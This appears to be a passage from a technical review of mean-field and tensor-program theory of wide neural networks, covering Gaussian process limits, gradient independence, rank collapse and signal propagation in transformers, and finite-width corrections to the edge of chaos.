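The Gaussian process limit follows from the theorem. With the last layer fixed, the outputs $v\cdot y/\sqrt N$ for several inputs are exactly Gaussian because $v$ is Gaussian. Their covariances are averages over the last layer, and by the theorem these averages converge to fixed numbers. The layers can have different widths that grow at different rates, as long as the smallest width goes to infinity.

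A recursion for the kernel can be impractical to compute. For a GRU, a gated recurrent network, it contains integrals with as many dimensions as there are time steps. Yang replaces tanh and the gate function with versions of the error function, which turns each integral into the probability that a set of correlated Gaussian variables are all positive. Standard software can compute this probability.

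### Why a reused matrix causes no trouble

The proof handles reused matrices with a method called Gaussian conditioning, which Bolthausen introduced in statistical physics. Suppose the program has already computed $y=Wx$. This fixes what $W$ does to $x$ and leaves it completely random in every perpendicular direction. Given $x$ and $y$, the matrix therefore has the same distribution as

$$\frac{y\,x^T}{|x|^2}+\widetilde W\left(I-\frac{x\,x^T}{|x|^2}\right),$$

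where $\widetilde W$ is a new, independent copy of $W$. Applied to a later vector $x'$, it gives

$$\frac{x\cdot x'}{|x|^2}\,y+\widetilde W x'_\perp ,$$

with $x'_\perp$ the part of $x'$ perpendicular to $x$. The result is a multiple of the old vector plus fresh Gaussian noise.

The variances of the two parts add up to $\sigma_w^2|x'|^2/N$, the same as for a new matrix. Reusing $W$ affects only the correlation between $Wx'$ and $y$. The vector $x'$ may depend on $y$ in any way, since both are fixed before $\widetilde W$ is drawn.

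Yang's proof repeats this step for every product in the program. When there are several earlier products, the formula includes the inverse of a matrix of inner products between the earlier vectors. This inverse could grow without bound if those vectors became linearly dependent only in the limit. Much of the proof shows that this can't happen in ordinary NETSOR programs, but the extended programs require an extra assumption that it doesn't.

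### Two steps of a recurrent network

A small example shows what sharing a matrix changes. Take a vanilla recurrent network with no biases and a random starting vector $h^0$, and give it two sequences, $a$ and $b$. The pre-activations for sequence $a$ are

$$h_a^1=W\phi(h^0)+Vx_a^1,\qquad h_a^2=W\phi(h_a^1)+Vx_a^2,$$

and those for $b$ have the same form. Let $\phi$ be ReLU, $\sigma_w^2=2$ and the length of $h^0$ be 1. Suppose every input adds 0.5 to the variance and the four inputs are perpendicular to one another.

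At the first step, both sequences receive the same vector $W\phi(h^0)$, which has variance 1. Adding the inputs brings each length to 1.5 and leaves the covariance at 1, so the correlation is 0.667. At the second step, the ReLU map takes this correlation to 0.725. The recurrent part has variance 1.5, so its covariance is $0.725 \times 1.5$, or about 1.09. Adding the inputs raises each length to 2 and lowers the correlation to 0.54.

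None of these numbers would change if the second step used a new matrix, because the recursion within a time step is the same for tied and untied weights.

The covariance between different steps does change. For $h_a^1$ and $h_b^2$ it is

$$\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\!\left[\phi(Z^0)\,\phi(Z_b^1)\right]=\frac{\sqrt{1.5}}{\pi}\approx0.39,$$

whereas with a new matrix it would be 0. The conditioning formula gives the same number. The recurrent part of $h_b^2$ is 0.39 times the old vector $W\phi(h^0)$ plus fresh noise, and the old vector accounts for about 10 percent of its variance.

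Yang tested the theory on random recurrent networks with 1,000 neurons. Each network processed two sentences, of seven and nine words, and gave an output after every word. Across 100,000 random networks, the joint distribution of the two final outputs matched the predicted Gaussian very closely. The covariances of all 16 outputs varied between networks, typically by at most a tenth of their size.

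However, nine steps is well below Seleznova's limit for linear recurrent networks, which is about $\sqrt N$ steps, or 32 at this width. Tied and untied weights give the same covariances within a step at infinite width, so any difference between them in vanilla networks with an output only at the last step must come from finite width.

In gated networks, by contrast, the state carries over old gate values, so in Yang's GRU recursion the covariance at one step depends on the covariances between gates at *different* steps. Tied weights affect these covariances at any width. Suppose half the neurons have a gate that stays at 0.99 and the other half have one that stays at 0.5. After 50 steps, about 0.3 of the old state remains on average. If every gate instead took one of the two values at random at each step, the average would be $0.745^{50}$, or less than one millionth.

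Real gates lie between these extremes, but the example suggests that some of the deviations Chen et al. and Gilboa et al. saw in gated networks with tied weights may persist in wider networks.

### When the gradient independence assumption holds

*Tensor Programs I* covers only the forward pass. Backpropagation multiplies by the transpose of each weight matrix, and mean field calculations had long treated this transpose as independent of the original matrix. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* points out that even the original derivation of the neural tangent kernel made this assumption implicitly. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, adds transposes to the language and shows that the assumption gives the right answer if the output weights have mean zero, are independent of all other parameters and appear nowhere else in the network.

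It may seem odd that a condition on the output layer settles a question about the hidden matrices. A counterexample from the paper shows why it does. Take a hidden layer whose outputs $x$ all equal 1, followed by $h=Wx$ with $\sigma_w^2=1$ and the activation function $\phi(h)=h^2$. Let the network's output be the plain average of the last layer, so that there are no random output weights. Apart from a factor of $1/N$, the gradient with respect to $x$ is

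$$2\,W^Th=2\,W^TW x .$$

Entry $i$ contains the sum $2\sum_jW_{ji}^2$, in which every term is positive, and this sum is close to 2. The entries therefore have mean 2 and variance 4, so their mean square is 8. If $W^T$ were independent of $W$, each entry would be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and the mean square would be 4.

With random output weights $v_j$ and the usual division by $\sqrt N$ at the output, the sum becomes $2\sum_jv_jW_{ji}^2$. Its terms have random signs and largely cancel, leaving a total of order $1/\sqrt N$. More generally, any path connecting a matrix to its own transpose passes through the output layer, and random output weights make the contributions of such paths cancel. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) gives a second proof, which treats the gradients as products of large random matrices.

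The condition holds for most networks at initialisation, which justifies the gradient recursions for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks. Language models that reuse their table of word vectors as output weights do not meet it as stated, though the assumption may still hold for them. Training also breaks the independence, because the first gradient step moves the output weights in a direction that depends on the hidden weights.

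The theorem assumes that every function grows no faster than a polynomial, but the derivative of batch normalisation can become infinite. The small constant $\epsilon$ added to the variance prevents this. Yang also computed the tangent kernel of a ReLU network with batch normalisation and found that simulations agreed with it.

In a recurrent network, the assumption treats the backward weights as independent of the forward ones, but the backward pass still uses the same $W^T$ at every step. The gradient on $W$ is a sum over time steps, so the tangent kernel contains a term for every pair of steps. If the only output comes at the last step, Yang's recursion gives zero for every term that pairs different steps, so a vanilla recurrent network has the same infinite-width tangent kernel as its counterpart with untied weights. With an output at every step, or an average over steps, these terms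 remain and the kernels generally differ.

### What lies outside the theorem

The argument fails if a layer has fixed width, because averages over its neurons stay random. In a linear network with one layer of 10 neurons, the variance of the next layer's pre-activations is an average of 10 squared Gaussian numbers, which varies by about 45 percent between draws of the weights. The output is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, and its fourth moment is 20 percent larger than that of a Gaussian with the same variance. Very deep residual networks with narrow branches avoid this problem only because the averaging happens across layers.

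The weights need not be Gaussian in every part of the network. A pre-activation in a wide layer sums many terms, so uniform weights with the same variance as Gaussian ones lead to the same limit. But each neuron has only one bias, and a first-layer neuron has a fixed number of inputs, so the shape of the bias and first-layer weight distributions still matters at any width. Golikov and Yang extended the tensor program theorems to non-Gaussian weights in 2022.

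The theorem does not cover heavy-tailed weights with infinite variance, because a few of them dominate each sum and the central limit theorem does not apply. The recurrent networks of Xie and colleagues have such weights.

The theorem also keeps the program fixed as $N$ grows, so it does not cover networks whose depth grows along with their width. In a ReLU network with Gaussian weights, the relative variance of the length grows by about $5/N$ per layer. It is about 0.005 after 10 layers of 10,000 neurons, but 0.5 after 100 layers of 1,000. If depth grows in proportion to width, the relative variance does not go to zero as $N$ grows.

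### How the 2017 guess has fared

The recursions for the different architectures now make it possible to test the guess of Schoenholz and colleagues.

| Architecture | Boundary between order and chaos |
|---|---|
| Convolutional | Same as in a fully connected network |
| Vanilla recurrent, identical inputs | Same, with the variance from the inputs added to $\sigma_b^2$ |
| Vanilla recurrent, different inputs | None for correlations, though gradients still follow $\chi_1$ |
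| Fully connected with dropout | None for correlations |
| Gated recurrent | Depends on the gate biases as well as the weights |
| Residual, with branches of fixed size | None, because gradients grow at every setting |
| Layer normalisation | Moved; for tanh it lies at $\sigma_b^2\approx0.07\,\sigma_w^2$ |
| Batch normalisation | None, because $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ have no effect |

The guess, taken literally, is right for convolutional networks and for vanilla recurrent networks with identical inputs, and wrong for the rest. The exceptions include dropout, which was already in the 2017 paper, and residual connections and normalisation, which most modern networks rely on. The method of finding a fixed point and computing the slope there still applies, but the slope has to come from each architecture's own equations.

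The guess is more accurate if "controlled by" means that the critical point shapes the behaviour of nearby networks, as the analogy with renormalisation suggests. For example, with dropout and a smooth activation function, the depth scale at the former edge of chaos is about $1/(2\sqrt{\kappa h})$, where $\kappa$ comes from the fully connected correlation map.

Different inputs to a vanilla recurrent network have the same effect, with $h=\sigma_v^2R\,(1-c_x)/q^*$. In the earlier tanh example, the inputs contribute a variance of 0.05. If the two sequences' inputs have a correlation of 0.9, $h$ is about 0.009 and the memory lasts roughly 13 steps, almost the same values as for 1 percent dropout in the corresponding fully connected network.

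## Transformers as a test of the general theorem

Yang's 2019 theorem covers attention, the operation at the centre of a transformer, but only with a scaling that ordinary transformers do not use. A transformer works on a sequence of $T$ tokens, such as words or patches of an image, and represents each token by a vector of $N$ numbers. Self-attention multiplies each vector by three weight matrices, which gives the token a query $Q_i$, a key $K_i$ and a value $V_i$. Its output for token $i$ is

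$$y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{T}A_{ij}V_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{Q_i\cdot K_j}{\sqrt d},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The function that turns the scores $s_{ij}$ into attention weights $A_{ij}$ is called the softmax. The weights for one token are positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. One set of query, key and value matrices is a head. Most layers run several heads side by side and combine their outputs with a further weight matrix. A transformer block consists of an attention layer and a small fully connected network that acts on each token separately. Both are residual branches, usually with layer normalisation.

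### Heads as a second kind of width

A score is a sum of $d$ products. If the query and key weights are independent, each product has mean zero and the sum is typically of size $\sqrt d$. As $d$ goes to infinity, dividing by $\sqrt d$ therefore keeps the score random and of order 1, while dividing by $d$ sends it to zero.

*Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) works out the consequences of each choice. With the usual $\sqrt d$ scaling, the attention weights of a single head stay random at any width, and all channels of the output share them. The scores form a bottleneck of $T^2$ numbers, so the output is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, as it was in the linear network with a layer of 10 neurons. For two perpendicular tokens and scores of variance 1, the fourth moment of the output is about 4 percent larger than that of a Gaussian. Hron and colleagues proved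 that the limit becomes Gaussian if the number of heads also goes to infinity, because the variance is then an average over many independent heads. With eight heads, the excess in this example falls to 0.5 percent.

Yang divided the query-key scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. This gives a Gaussian limit even with one head, but if the query and key weights are independent, every attention weight becomes $1/T$, so the layer averages all the tokens regardless of their content. Using the same matrix for queries and keys avoids this, since similar tokens then receive larger scores. But the attention pattern is still fixed for a given input, and Hron and colleagues proved that no fixed pattern can reproduce the kernel of a convolutional layer. With $\sqrt d$ scaling and many heads, a suitable distribution of scores can reproduce it, because different heads can attend to different offsets.

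Attention adds little accuracy in the infinite limit. On CIFAR-10, the best attention kernel reached 80.7 percent, compared with 80.4 percent for averaging over small neighbourhoods and 77.9 percent for averaging over the whole image.

### Eight tokens under uniform attention

The signals of different tokens covary because they pass through the same weights, so $c$ can now stand for the correlation between two tokens of one sequence. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues calculated how $c$ changes when every attention weight is $1/T$ in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022). They found that these uniform weights are a surprisingly good approximation for random transformers with about 512 numbers per token.

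In an example with eight perpendicular tokens of length $q=1$ and value weights of variance $1/N$, every token receives the same output, the value of the average token. Without a skip connection, the eight tokens are therefore identical after one layer.

With a skip connection, the layer adds one common random vector to every token. Let $p$ be the mean product of two different tokens and $m=p+(q-p)/T$ the mean square of the average token. Then

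$$q\to q+m,\qquad p\to p+m,\qquad m\to 2m .$$

The difference $q-p$ stays at 1 while $m$ doubles in every layer, so after $l$ layers

$$c=1-\frac1q,\qquad q=1+\frac{2^l-1}{8}.$$

If a branch factor of $1/\sqrt L$ multiplies the attention output, $m$ grows by only $1+1/L$ per layer, and by less than a factor of $e$ in total. A third possibility is to normalise the tokens before they enter the branch. The correlations at the output are then as follows:

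| Layers | Plain skip connection | Branch factor $1/\sqrt L$ | Normalised branch input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.99 |

Researchers call this merging rank collapse, because the matrix whose rows are the tokens approaches one with identical rows, which has rank 1. Unlike the merging of inputs in a fully connected network, rank collapse can still leave two sequences with different outputs if their average tokens differ, but it removes the differences between positions within each sequence.

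### Why pure attention collapses so fast

Real scores are random, so the attention weights are uneven. Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, derived the average effect of one attention layer on tokens that all have length 1 and correlation $c$. Let $\sigma_A^2$ be the variance of the scores, which is 1 under the standard initialisation, and define

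$$w(s)=\frac{1}{1+(T-1)\,e^{-s(1-c)}} .$$

The outputs then have length $w+(1-w)\,c$ with $s=\sigma_A^2$, and the covariance of two different outputs has the same form with $s=\sigma_A^2c$. Here $w$ is the probability that two picks made according to the attention weights select the same token, so it equals $1/T$ under uniform attention. With 256 tokens, $\sigma_A^2=1$ and $c=0.5$, the outputs of the attention layer have a correlation of 0.999.

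Near $c=1$ the formula simplifies to

$$1-c^l\approx\sigma_A^2\,\frac{T-1}{T^2}\left(1-c^{l-1}\right)^3 .$$

The slope of this correlation map at $c=1$ is zero. An ordered fully connected layer multiplies a small difference by the constant $\chi_1$, but an attention layer without a skip connection cubes it. With eight tokens, a difference of 0.1 falls to about $10^{-4}$ after one layer and $10^{-13}$ after two.

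Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, had already proved this cubic rate as an upper bound for any weights that are not too large, without averaging over random weights. Their proof uses the fact that adding the same amount to all of one token's scores does not change the softmax output. When the tokens are nearly equal, the attention patterns of two tokens therefore differ only in proportion to the square of the differences between tokens. Multiplying by those differences once more gives the cube. In their experiments, pure attention networks collapsed both before and after training.

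Dong and colleagues also argued that skip connections prevent collapse, but their proof shows only that some choices of weights avoid it, such as value weights of zero. Noci and colleagues proved that with random weights and a branch factor that does not shrink with depth, the correlation still tends to 1, as in the first column of the table.

Long sequences cause a further problem. Each row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so the matrix preserves what all tokens have in common and shrinks most differences between them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) identifies the resulting gap between the matrix's two largest eigenvalues as a cause of collapse when the context grows, even at a fixed depth. It proposes removing the dominant direction from every attention matrix.

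### Large scores and the opposite failure

Increasing $\sigma_A^2$ makes attention more selective, which slows the merging. In long sequences, however, the softmax has a sharp transition at $\sigma_A^2 = 2\ln T$, which is about 11 for 256 tokens. The largest of $T$ independent Gaussian scores is about $\sigma_A\sqrt{2\ln T}$, and above the transition the few largest scores dominate the sum in the softmax, so each token attends to only a few others. This is called entropy collapse. The tokens remain distinct, but once a single weight is close to 1, small changes to the queries and keys hardly affect it, so the queries and keys receive little gradient.

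The formula of Cowsik and colleagues is unreliable here because it replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages. They note that this is valid only while no single term dominates the softmax. For perpendicular tokens, the formula puts the transition at $\sigma_A^2\approx\ln T$, half the correct value.

### What collapse does to learning

Rank collapse also deprives the queries and keys of gradients, for a different reason. If all the values are identical, every weighted average of them is the same, so changing the attention weights cannot change the output. Noci and colleagues calculated how the squared derivatives of an attention layer's output depend on the correlation:

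$$\text{values: }\;\propto 1+(T-1)\,c,\qquad \text{queries and keys: }\;\propto(1-c)^2 .$$

After ten layers with a plain skip connection, the correlation between tokens is $c=0.992$. With eight tokens of fixed length at this correlation, the squared derivative for the values is about 8 times as large as it would be if the tokens were perpendicular, while the squared derivative for the queries is smaller by a factor of about 17,000.

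One learning rate cannot suit both kinds of weight, which may be part of the reason why transformers usually need Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. To test this, Noci and colleagues trained translation models with six encoder and six decoder blocks and measured their BLEU score, where higher is better. Plain stochastic gradient descent with layer normalisation scored 31.4. Replacing the normalisation with a branch factor of $1/\sqrt L$ raised this to 32.8. Most of the improvement came from balancing the gradients with an additional factor inside the softmax, which controls the size of the query and key gradients. This raised the score to 35.7, slightly above the 35.4 of Adam with ordinary layer normalisation.

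*Force without transmission* (2026) tested whether training can undo a collapse. It collapsed small transformers by weakening their skip connections, then continued training copies of them with different treatments. None of the loss terms it tried on the token representations reversed the collapse. Entropy collapse seems easier to repair, since earlier work had reversed it with an added loss term.

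### Two boundaries instead of one

With large enough weights, the fully connected part of a block can counteract attention by pushing tokens apart. Cowsik and colleagues studied this balance in blocks that multiply the stream by $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$ and each branch by $\alpha$. The fully connected branch uses tanh, with weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ and no biases.

Start with nearly identical tokens. Attention adds almost the same vector to each of them, so the squared difference between two tokens changes by a factor of $1-\alpha^2$. Let $g$ be the corresponding factor for the fully connected step, including its skip connection. Over a whole block, the logarithm of the factor is

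$$\lambda_a=\ln\left[(1-\alpha^2)\,g\right].$$

Cowsik and colleagues call this the angle exponent. If it is negative, the tokens merge, and if it is positive, they separate until every pair has the same correlation, as in the ordered and chaotic phases of a fully connected network.

Gradients behave differently because attention also links the tokens on the way back. The part of the gradient that is the same for all tokens returns through the attention branch as well as the skip connection, which gives a gradient exponent of

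$$\lambda_g=\ln\left[\left(1-\alpha^2+\frac{\alpha^2}{q^*}\right)g\right].$$

In a plain fully connected network, $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_g$ would both equal $\ln\chi_1$. In the transformer, $\lambda_g$ is larger than $\lambda_a$ whenever the attention branch is active. With $\alpha^2=1/8$, $q^*=1$ and $g$ chosen so that $\lambda_a=0$, the squared gradient still grows by 14 percent per block, or by a factor of about 8.5 over 16 blocks.

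Cowsik and colleagues count four phases, one for each combination of merging or separating tokens with vanishing or exploding gradients. Their formulas, which apply near the collapsed state, allow only three. Near that state, tokens cannot separate while gradients vanish, because $\lambda_g$ exceeds $\lambda_a$. Both exponents can be zero only in the limit of weak attention branches, which is another reason to use branch factors of $1/\sqrt L$.

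### Predicting the loss of a trained transformer

In simulations with 16 layers and 256 tokens, each a 64-dimensional vector, the average token lengths and correlations closely followed the theory. At $\alpha^2=1/8$, the boundary between merging and separating tokens was near $\sigma_w=2$. The theory assumes that every pair of tokens has the same correlation, so Cowsik and colleagues also started with two groups of tokens, where tokens in the same group were more alike than tokens in different groups. The difference between the groups faded with depth.

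They then trained 16-layer transformers to classify food photographs into 101 categories, varying $\alpha$ up to 0.95 and $\sigma_w$ from 0.2 to 4. Each network trained for 15 passes through the data. The lowest test loss reached rose as either exponent moved away from zero, and some networks with one exponent at zero still did badly. A fitted formula that used only the larger of the two weighted distances from zero predicted the final loss well, up to 4.6, the loss from guessing.

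Cowsik and colleagues conclude that having both exponents at zero is necessary and sufficient for a low loss. Testing one small architecture on one dataset while varying two settings is not enough to support this conclusion, especially as they fitted the weights in the formula to the same kind of results it predicts. The experiment does show that the initial state can be used to rule out many bad settings before training.

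*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives formulas for the sizes of signals and gradients throughout a language model, including the effects of dropout and of correlations between tokens. The paper uses these formulas to design an initialisation and scaling scheme that keeps both sizes close to 1, which made it possible to train models with 1,000 layers.

### Layer normalisation before or after the block

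The original transformer normalises the stream after each addition (post-norm). Most deep language models instead normalise the input of each branch, without normalising the stream itself (pre-norm). In the example with eight tokens, post-norm divides all tokens by the same number after each layer, which does not affect their correlation. The correlations therefore match those in the column for a plain skip connection, where each layer eventually halves $1-c$.

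Under pre-norm, the stream's length grows in proportion to $l$, as in other residual networks with normalised branches, so $1-c$ falls only like $1/l$. Pre-norm therefore slows the collapse from exponential to a power of depth but does not stop it. In simulations, Noci and colleagues also found that correlations rose more slowly with pre-norm, and that the placement of the normalisation made little difference once branches were scaled by $1/\sqrt L$. In their six-block translation models trained with Adam, post-norm scored 35.4 and pre-norm 35.1, so the slower collapse brought no advantage at that depth.

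The fully connected branches can also cause a collapse. *Transforming Rank* (2026) studied random residual stacks with ReLU, whose outputs are never negative and so have a common mean. With pre-norm, the effective number of directions the signals occupied collapsed at every width tested. Layer normalisation slowed this more than RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean, because layer normalisation keeps the mean in the stream from re-entering the branch. But ReLU then creates a new mean in the branch's output, and only a normalisation that subtracts the mean from that output prevented the collapse.

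The placement of layer normalisation affects gradients as residual networks suggest. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) derived recursions for transformers with attention and found that gradients in pre-norm models grow as a power of depth. The predictions matched measurements in deep vision transformers. Some newer designs replace layer normalisation with a tanh-like function applied to each number separately, and their gradients grow as a stretched exponential, like the $e^{A\sqrt L}$ of tanh residual networks. As in those networks, the extra growth from each layer falls only like $1/\sqrt l$ with a saturating tanh, compared with $1/l$ under layer normalisation. Alekseev argues that this is why such models need more careful tuning.

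### How much of the fully connected picture survives

The method carries over well to transformers. Identical tokens are still a fixed point, the slope of the map there still separates an ordered phase from a chaotic one, and $1/|\lambda_a|$ is a depth scale. If the fully connected step leaves small differences unchanged and $\alpha^2=1/8$, this scale is about 7.5 blocks. At $\lambda_a=0$ the scale diverges, and the remaining difference between tokens falls like $1/l$, as in tanh networks at the edge of chaos.

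The single condition $\chi_1=1$ does not carry over to transformers, because signals and gradients have separate boundaries. The score variance and the context length also matter, and neither has a counterpart in a fully connected network. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) similarly describes separate transitions for the forward and backward passes, and recommends initialising where they meet.

The formulas do not cover the causal attention used in language models, where a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so pairs of tokens are no longer interchangeable. Cowsik and colleagues measured both exponents numerically with causal attention. Both tended to be larger than without the restriction, which moved the boundaries to smaller weights and weaker branches, but the gradient boundary still lay below the token boundary.

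## How far the infinite-width results hold at real widths

An average over $N$ neurons differs from its infinite-width value by a relative error of about $1/\sqrt N$. This is only a few percent at ordinary widths, but an error of this size arises in every layer of a deep network. Whether the errors accumulate depends on the slope of the map from one layer's average to the next.

For tanh, the length map shrinks errors in the length. At $\sigma_b^2=0.05$ on the edge of chaos its slope is about 0.52, so each layer passes on about half of the old error and adds a new one. The variances of these errors form a geometric series with sum $1/(1-0.52^2)\approx1.4$, so at any depth the variance of the length is at most about 1.4 times what a single layer produces.

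When the slope is 1, errors from earlier layers do not shrink, and after $L$ layers their total relative variance is of order $L/N$. This happens to the length in a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2=2$, and to the distance between two nearby inputs in any fully connected network on the edge of chaos. Finite-width corrections grow as the depth scale diverges, as Fernandez Sarmiento also notes. The theory therefore needs the widest layers at the settings that carry signals furthest.

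### A log-normal law for ReLU networks

Take a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2=2$ and no biases, and let $q^l$ be the variance of the pre-activations in layer $l$ of one particular network, given the layer before. With standard Gaussian numbers $z_j$,

$$q^l=q^{l-1}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N2\,\phi(z_j)^2 .$$

Each term $2\phi(z)^2$ is 0 half the time and $2z^2$ otherwise. Its mean is 1 and its mean square is $4\cdot\tfrac12\cdot3=6$, so its variance is 5. The average over $N$ neurons is thus a random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/N$. Since $\ln(1+\epsilon)\approx\epsilon-\epsilon^2/2$, the logarithm of the factor has mean $-5/(2N)$ and variance $5/N$. The layers have independent weights, so these logarithms add up to an approximately Gaussian number:

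$$\ln\frac{q^L}{q^0}\approx\mathcal N\!\left(-\frac\beta2,\;\beta\right),\qquad\beta=\frac{5L}{N}.$$

A network with 50 layers of 250 neurons has $\beta=1$. The mean squared length over many such networks stays constant, but the typical squared length is only $e^{-1/2}\approx0.61$ times that mean. About two thirds of networks have a squared length between 0.22 and 1.65 times the mean.

| $L/N$ | Variance of the logarithm | Typical value / mean | Networks below the mean |
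|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.61 | 69% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.08 | 87% |

*Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proved this law for the Jacobian of a ReLU network applied to a fixed vector. If the layers differ in width, $\beta$ is 5 times the sum of $1/N_l$ over the layers, so one layer of 10 neurons adds as much variance as 25 layers of 250. The proof flips the signs of the weights at random, which leaves the distribution of the network unchanged, and shows that the ReLU slopes behave like independent coin tosses. It does not require the gradient independence assumption. The same $\beta$ also describes how much the size of a gradient varies between networks.

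The law also shows why the order of the two limits matters. If the width goes to infinity at fixed depth, $\beta$ goes to 0 and the length stays constant, but the typical length shrinks to zero if the depth goes to infinity at fixed width.

Larger weights can correct the typical length but not the spread. Setting $\sigma_w^2=2e^{5/(2N)}$, which is about 2.02 for 250 neurons, keeps the typical length constant. The mean then grows with depth, and the variance of the logarithm is still $5L/N$.

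### How quickly the limits set in

Hanin and Nica's quantitative central limit theorem bounds the largest gap between the cumulative probabilities of the log length and those of its Gaussian limit. For layers of equal width, the bound is of order $(L/N^2)^{1/5}$. At a fixed ratio $L/N$, the width must grow 32-fold to halve the bound. For 50 layers of 250 neurons, the bound is about 0.24 times an unspecified constant, so the theorem guarantees little at this size, though the approximation may be much better in practice.

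Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, cite an even looser guarantee, an earlier proof that the tangent kernel of a ReLU network with $L$ layers is close to its infinite-width value if the width is of order $L^6\log L$. For ten layers, this means a width of more than two million neurons, again up to a constant. Their own measurements suggest that the required width grows only in proportion to $L$.

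### The edge of chaos moves

The distance between two nearby inputs is also a product of random factors, one per layer. Caesar treats its logarithm as a random walk. For the squared distance, the average step per layer is

$$\ln\chi_1+\frac{a_1}{N},$$

where $a_1$ is negative and depends on the activation function. Most of $a_1$ comes from the effect already seen in ReLU lengths, that the logarithm of a fluctuating average is on average below the logarithm of its mean. The rest comes from fluctuations in the length and from chance alignment between the signal and the difference between the two inputs. For a linear network $a_1=-1$, for ReLU it is $-2.5$, and for tanh at $\sigma_b^2=0.05$ it is the $-1.68$ already given for gradients.

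At $\chi_1=1$ the typical distance therefore shrinks. In a tanh network with 64 neurons per layer, the squared distance falls by a factor of about 14 over a hundred layers. The typical distance stays constant only if the weight variance exceeds its infinite-width critical value by about $7.9/N$. This first-order formula gives a shift of 0.12 at $N=64$, while simulations give 0.14. From $N=256$ upwards, the formula and simulations agree within the statistical error. At $N=1000$ the shift is 0.008, less than half a percent of the critical value of 1.761.

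Without biases the shift is larger, of order $1/\sqrt N$, because $\chi_1$ hardly changes with the weight variance near $\sigma_w^2=1$. The critical weight variance is then about 1.31 at $N=64$ and 1.13 at $N=256$.

The mean squared distance over many networks can differ from the squared distance in a typical network. Suppose the squared distance starts at 1 and each layer multiplies it by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean stays at 1, but a typical network has equal numbers of both factors, so its squared distance is multiplied by $1.1\times0.9=0.99$ every two layers and falls to about 0.6 after a hundred. A few networks with mostly large factors keep the mean from falling. In the tanh network at $\chi_1=1$, the mean squared distance grows slightly, so keeping it constant would require a weight variance slightly *below* the infinite-width value.

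This difference explains a disagreement in earlier work. Calculations that expand averages over networks in powers of $L/N$ had found no shift of the critical point at first order, while simulations, which followed individual networks and so measured the typical distance, had found the transition at larger weight variances. Any shift is also hard to recognise in the expansions, because at a fixed depth a change of order $1/N$ in the growth rate multiplies the result by $e^{aL/N}\approx1+aL/N$, which looks like an ordinary small correction. The change appears as a displaced boundary only when $L$ is comparable to $N$, where the first few terms of the expansion are no longer enough.

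The same shift stabilises gradients. In tanh networks with 64 neurons per layer at the infinite-width edge, the median squared gradient 96 layers before the output was 0.08 times its value at the output, while the mean was 1.6 times its value there. At the corrected edge, the median was 0.83 times its output value.

The correction can differ between signals in the same network. Caesar sent 200 pairs of nearby inputs through each of 1,000 networks with 200 layers of 64 neurons, at the infinite-width edge. The distance shrank for 93 percent of the pairs. About 40 percent of the variance in the log distance was common to all pairs in a network, and the rest varied from pair to pair.

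With orthogonal weights, only the activation function causes fluctuations, and the shift is about a quarter as large. The theory is less accurate in this case and overestimates the measured drift and shift by roughly 15 to 20 percent. Caesar has not found out why.

The correction also affects training less than one would expect from these numbers. In networks with 96 layers of 64 neurons trained on MNIST, test accuracy was 90.3 percent at the corrected edge and 89.3 percent at the infinite-width edge, a difference within the statistical error.

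### A scaling law for correlations

For inputs that are not close together, the random fluctuations compete with the slow merging that already occurs at infinite width. Tamai and colleagues simulated tanh networks with 50 to 400 neurons per layer at the infinite-width critical point for $\sigma_b=0.3$, averaging over 10,000 random draws. When they plotted $N(1-c)$ against $l/N$, the curves for different widths fell on top of one another. A simple equation for $\rho=1-c$ describes the common curve:

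$$\frac{d\rho}{dl}=-\frac{\mu}{N}\,\rho-\kappa\rho^2 .$$

The first term is the finite-width correction, with $\mu\approx0.66$ fitted to the simulations. The second describes how inputs merge at infinite width, with $\kappa\approx0.23$. For two inputs that start perpendicular, the equation gives $1-c\approx0.041$ after 100 layers at infinite width, 0.038 at $N=400$ and 0.019 at $N=50$. The depth scale is infinite in the mean field theory, but at finite width it is about $N/\mu$, or 1.5 layers per neuron of width.

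This average shrinks faster at finite width, even though the mean distance between *nearby* inputs grows. The term in $\rho^2$ causes the difference. Fluctuations raise the average of $\rho^2$ above the square of the average $\rho$, so merging limits the distance in the few networks where it has grown large. The fitted $\mu$ is therefore a property of this average, and Caesar's $a_1$ cannot replace it.

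Tamai and colleagues propose $N\ge\mu L$ as the condition for the infinite-width theory to be a reasonable approximation. This standard is lenient, since at $N=\mu L$ and large depth their equation gives a $1-c$ that is only 58 percent of the infinite-width value. Getting within 10 percent takes about five times that width, or roughly three times the depth. They also find that critical points with a larger $\kappa$ have a larger $\mu$, so networks that merge inputs faster need more width.

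In convolutional networks with few channels, the fluctuations also vary across the image. Tamai and colleagues found that $1-c$ followed the power laws of directed percolation, a model of processes that spread or die out at random, in one-dimensional networks with 10 channels and two-dimensional networks with 5. If this holds generally, depth should be compared with the image's side length raised to a power of about 1.6 in one dimension and 1.8 in two. The evidence is limited to very few channels, and the researchers chose the critical weight variance to make the curves coincide.

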